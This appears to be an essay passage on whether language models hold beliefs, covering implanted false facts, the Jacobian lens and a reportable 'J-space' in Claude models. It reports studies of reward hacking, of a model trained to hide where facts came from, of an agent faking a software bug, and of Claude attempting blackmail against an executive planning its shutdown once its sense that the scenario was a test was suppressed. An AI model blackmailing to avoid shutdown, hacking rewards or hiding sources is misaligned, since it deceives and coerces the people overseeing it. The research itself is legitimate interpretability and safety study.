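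Intervening on a model's activations gives better evidence. Marks and Tegmark changed activations along the direction that seemed to represent truth, and the model's verdicts on statements changed accordingly. So the model uses the information for at least one purpose, judging statements true or false. To show that the information has the role of a belief, we would have to make the same change while the model was planning a menu or working out when the meeting was, and find that its answers changed there too.

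Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. When the original Qwen received a false fact in its prompt, the lens strongly showed words such as "false" and "wrong". In the specially trained model, it hardly showed them. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't silently rejecting the fact, though a state can be unconnected to the word "false" without being a belief.

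### Associations or inferences?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their test resembles the one for implicit attitudes. If a transition from one thought to another can be changed only by repeated exposure or a new pairing, and not by argument, it is probably an association. They think all transitions in language models are like this. They compare further training to repeated exposure and human ratings to reward and punishment, and they deny that chatting with a model counts as giving it reasons.

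Their argument is strongest about how facts get into the weights. The model acquired the 450°F claim through repetition in 40,000 documents rather than from a baker's good reason for it, and the apparent credibility of the people quoted made little difference. But a state acquired by repetition might still serve as a premise. People learn their multiplication tables by repetition and use them to check a bill. Finding out whether the stored temperature can serve as a premise requires tests like the one about the meeting, where nobody has paired the temperature with the answer.

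Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give a reason to be cautious about assuming that implanted attitudes affect a model's behaviour widely. Models sometimes learn to "reward hack", exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly, and this can make them behave badly in other ways. Telling a model during training that such exploits are acceptable prevents the wider bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent it with documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The resulting models spoke favourably of reward hacking, but still behaved badly in other ways after learning to do it.

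The models could have drawn a wider lesson from reward hacking even if they had really come to accept that it was harmless, just as people who sincerely think gambling is harmless can still be changed by it. Expecting otherwise treats training as though a model reasoned its way to its new habits. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning when they added a new association but were unreliable when they had to override an old one, which suggests that the new attitude didn't replace what the model had stored before.

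### Whose belief is it?

Even a model that passed all five tests might be playing a part. Language models can write dialogue for almost anyone, and Ward and colleagues treat coherent belief as a trait of the character a model is acting. They measure this trait only from what the model says. An actor playing a baker in a world where ovens run hotter would give the same answers as a real baker there, including the answer about the meeting.

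Slocum and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by telling an ordinary model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions, but its performance dropped sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on documents held on to most of their false facts even when they were told that they had learned something false and should say what they really believed. So they weren't just following an instruction to pretend, but training might still have taught them to play a role that includes insisting that the false facts are true.

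The worry is greater when researchers reward the performance directly. In a second stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for using the false facts without mentioning the prompt. They note that this makes their behavioural measure less trustworthy, because a model might learn to hide where a fact came from without treating it as its own knowledge.

We could test this by changing the character. Suppose we ask the cake model to write a scene in which a spiteful baker ruins a rival's cake by telling him the wrong temperature, without saying what the right one is. If the model treats 450°F as correct only when it writes as the helpful assistant that usually answers questions, the spiteful baker may well recommend 450°F as a sure way to burn the cake. If every character the model writes draws on the same stored fact, the spiteful baker should recommend a different temperature, and a truthful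 baker in the next scene should say 450°F.

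## Do a language model's reportable states do what beliefs do?

The cake model's false baking temperature stays in its weights whether or not anyone asks about cakes. When someone asks, some of the model's activations must carry the temperature to the answer, and these are the nearest thing it has to occurrent beliefs. Researchers can alter these activations while the model works, so they can remove whatever it is ready to report and see what it can still do, which psychologists can't do with people.

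In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on their company's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their tests from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes both reportable and widely usable by entering a shared workspace.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

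Every layer of a language model reads the list of numbers for each token and adds to it, and a fixed calculation turns the final list into scores for the next token. We can't read a middle layer's list as directly, because later layers still have to transform it.

The Jacobian lens estimates what those later layers usually do. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to the list at a middle layer would alter the final list, both at the same token and at later ones. For tiny changes the effect is nearly proportional to the change, so a grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe it. They averaged these matrices over 1,000 passages of text:

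*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

Here *h* is the list at the middle layer, and *h*′ is the final list at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a middle-layer list by *J* and then applying the model's usual final calculation ranks the words that the list generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

In a question about spiders' legs, a certain change might make both "spider" and "8" more likely, while in most other passages it would favour only "spider". Averaging across passages therefore keeps the connection to "spider" and loses the one to "8", which depends on the question. So the lens is a way to find what a model could talk about if the occasion arose, which is close to Stich's idea of access.

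The lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the list. There are more tokens than numbers in the list, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce any list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow mixtures of only a few directions, usually 25 at most, and call the set of lists these mixtures can produce the J-space. They can then divide any activation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and its content is coherent only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

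The researchers test what a direction does by swapping its strength with that of another direction. For "spider" and "ant", they measure how strongly an activation points along each direction, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Report, control and hidden steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model can report what is in the J-space, control it when instructed, reason with it, use it for many purposes, and do routine tasks without it.

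Researchers tested whether Claude could report these states by asking it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and Claude said soccer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, Claude said rugby. This is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. A more informative experiment used the whole pattern of activity that a concept produces, of which typically only 6 or 7 per cent lies in the J-space. Swapping the J-space parts of two such patterns put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers swapped the remainders at the same strength.

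To test control, researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-space during the copying, though the copied text didn't mention fruit. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. Telling Claude to ignore something also brought it into the J-space, though less often than telling Claude to think about it.

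The main test of reasoning used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the matching answer on 70 per cent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

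The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

### One country and several questions

The fourth property, flexible use, comes closest to Stich's inferential integration. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same change each time, swapping France for China. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports that the currency became the yuan. It points out that the change would have affected at most one answer if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question instead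 of drawing on a common store.

But the swap often failed. The researchers tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The appropriate new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, reasonably takes these results as evidence that different operations reuse a concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and swaps worked least well for numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

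Anthropic published invited comments from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one comment, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers another explanation of the two-step results. "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for French things, so swapping the country partly swaps the capital too, without a second step. He thinks this is unlikely in Claude because the two swaps work best at different layers.

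Nanda and two colleagues also tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and instructions had a moderate effect on what appeared in its J-space. Using the lens, they also found unspoken steps in multilingual prompts. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the rival explanation may well be true of Qwen. They could not replicate the experiments on poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes or to a weaker model. He still thinks that models have some working memory for intermediate results.

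The Hugging Face article describes a smaller check on Gemma 3 4B. As the model processed text about an animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first in three middle layers. The check didn't involve altering the activations, so it shows that the word was readable but not whether the model used it.

### What survives without the J-space

The fifth property is selectivity. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. Claude said French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

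They then suppressed the J-space more generally. At every token, they removed the ten most active directions over a range of layers, sparing those for the words Claude was most likely to say next, so that they wouldn't just be preventing it from saying them. Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected Claude's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, finding an answer in a passage, classifying a passage's sentiment, or judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

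Anthropic is only partly right to list the recall of simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space. Without it, Claude could still pick the correct answer from several, but it did badly on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions for which it had to produce the answer itself. People also find recognition easier than recall, as Lucille did with the von Trapp children, so whether Claude needs the J-space may depend as much on how we ask for a fact as on how simple the fact is.

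Like the judgments of the speaker who can't say why a sentence sounds wrong, Claude's acceptability judgments seem to depend mostly on processes it can't report. In another experiment, Claude predicted the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. It chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in its J-space. When the researchers instead asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the J-space at three places in the same passage.

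Asking Dora about rule *r* doesn't bring the rule to mind, whereas asking Claude about the part of speech makes that information reportable. Claude is more like the men in Hess's experiment. Stich thought that if somebody asked them about the pupils, they would form a new belief and the earlier state would stay as it was. He could only suppose this, but Gurnee and colleagues observed something similar in Claude. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place with no numbers in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered "46". When they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, Claude answered "65" but still broke its lines in the same places. So the count that guided the line breaks was a separate state from the count Claude reported, though both carried the same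 information.

### Adding one way and describing another

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of connections estimated the rough size of the sum. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

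An ordinary speaker who can't state her grammar usually knows that she can't, and says only that a sentence sounds wrong. Lindsey's model instead gave a fluent but false account of how it did addition, which makes it more like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who were often unaware of what had influenced them. A speaker can also give a false account if she was taught one. Someone who learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition may give this as a rule of her English and break it a minute later, because she is repeating the lesson but her language system produces her sentences. Similarly, the model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add in some other way.

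This doesn't conflict with the finding that Claude can report its intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A model could have access to these results without access to how it carried out each step. People can likewise use modus ponens without being able to state it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space has a blind spot of this kind, but say it isn't yet well documented.

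### Is there a common mechanism?

Stich suspected that a single mechanism explains why conscious access and inferential integration go together. If he was right, we would expect what we find in Claude, where the same small part of the activations supports both report and multi-step reasoning, and much routine processing doesn't depend on it.

But the lens finds only states that a model is disposed to put into words. If some states were available to all reasoning but impossible to report, as Fodor thought some might be, they would fall outside the J-space, and the lens would miss them however common they were. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this by locating the unspoken steps in 90 two-step prompts without the lens. They did so by averaging activity over different prompts that implied the same step. Swapping the J-space part of this activity changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials.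 Swapping the rest changed it on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. So for these concepts, hardly any of the reasoning bypassed the reportable form. However, these concepts all had convenient names, and an unreportable premise might not have one.

Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to later ones, also seem to specialise in J-space content. About 1 per cent of those in the middle layers pass on J-space directions especially strongly and faithfully. Researchers added the direction for a concept while Claude read a question, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude named the concept on 54 per cent of trials, but on only 9 per cent when the researchers switched off these heads. Switching off other heads caused no such drop.

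In their commentary on this evidence, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. They see signs that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects, but they don't think the experiments have established this. Concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms. The broad influence of J-space directions might also partly reflect how the lens selects them. If the representations don't form a single stream, access and integration might occur together in Claude without one mechanism behind them.

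A training experiment connects report and behaviour more directly. Stich's access criterion concerns what a person would say if asked. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks with questions, such as what the most honest action would be, and trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had faked a software bug, and graders scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared in the J-space, and suppressing them raised the score to 0.22. So changing what the model would say if asked also changed what it did when nobody asked. Nanda liked the experiment but thought that several theories could have inspired it.

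### Concepts, suppositions and beliefs

Even if the J-space has both of Stich's properties, its contents may not be beliefs, partly because they are momentary. While Claude answers a question about France, "France" is in its J-space, but the fact that Paris is the capital remains in the weights. Dehaene and Naccache also note that a conversation leaves Claude's weights unchanged, so what it learns there doesn't become a standing belief.

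A more serious difficulty is that the lens finds single words, and a word like "spider" can't be true or false, unlike the belief that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. This is Chalmers's problem of telling "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". In the France experiment, the J-space supplied only the country, and the rest of the thought came from the prompt.

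That experiment is therefore better evidence about whether the model has concepts than about whether it uses propositions as premises. A representation of France that the model uses to answer questions about capitals, languages and currencies partly meets Evans's generality constraint. Stich's test is stricter, because it requires a whole proposition to serve as a premise.

We could look for this in a model with an implanted fact, using the question about Tuesday's meeting. If the model uses the fact as a premise, some trace of it should appear in the J-space when the model works out the day, and replacing that trace with one of the true fact should change the model's answer to Monday. Since numbers gave the worst results in Claude, a fact about a country or an animal would work better than a baking temperature.

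The J-space also contains things that the model is merely entertaining. When Claude thinks about oranges because somebody told it to, it isn't taking anything to be true. The closest case to belief comes from a staged scenario in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Early in the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, Claude identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs instead of 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Something that functioned like a belief that the situation was staged had apparently affected both what Claude said and what it did. But Nanda points out that suppressing a word makes the model less likely to write it, and what a model writes in its reasoning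 affects what it does next. The suppression may therefore have changed Claude's behaviour by changing what it wrote.

### Comparing Claude with people

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory, suggested in their commentary that Anthropic try tests designed for people. One of the resulting experiments resembles the reversed instruction that the blindsight patient GY found so hard. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different one. In Claude, as in GY, information could produce the usual response without being available for following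 an instruction to reverse that response.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as their theory says it enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude blends of two country names. Activity in the early layers varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about the layer where the J-space begins to carry content, the activity settled on one country or the other. This gives the comparison some support, though large differences remain. The human workspace depends on loops of activity that can sustain a thought, while Claude processes each token in a single pass through its layers.

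None of this shows whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, partly because experience might require a living body or some other condition that humans meet and Claude doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that any further question remains once we understand how a system makes information available. Smithies thinks one does. He ties belief to conscious judgment, so on his view whether Claude believes anything depends on whether it has experiences.

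Claude's descriptions of itself don't help much. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but in flatter, more mechanical language. The same happened when they asked it to describe how a person feels while waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, including an imagined person's.
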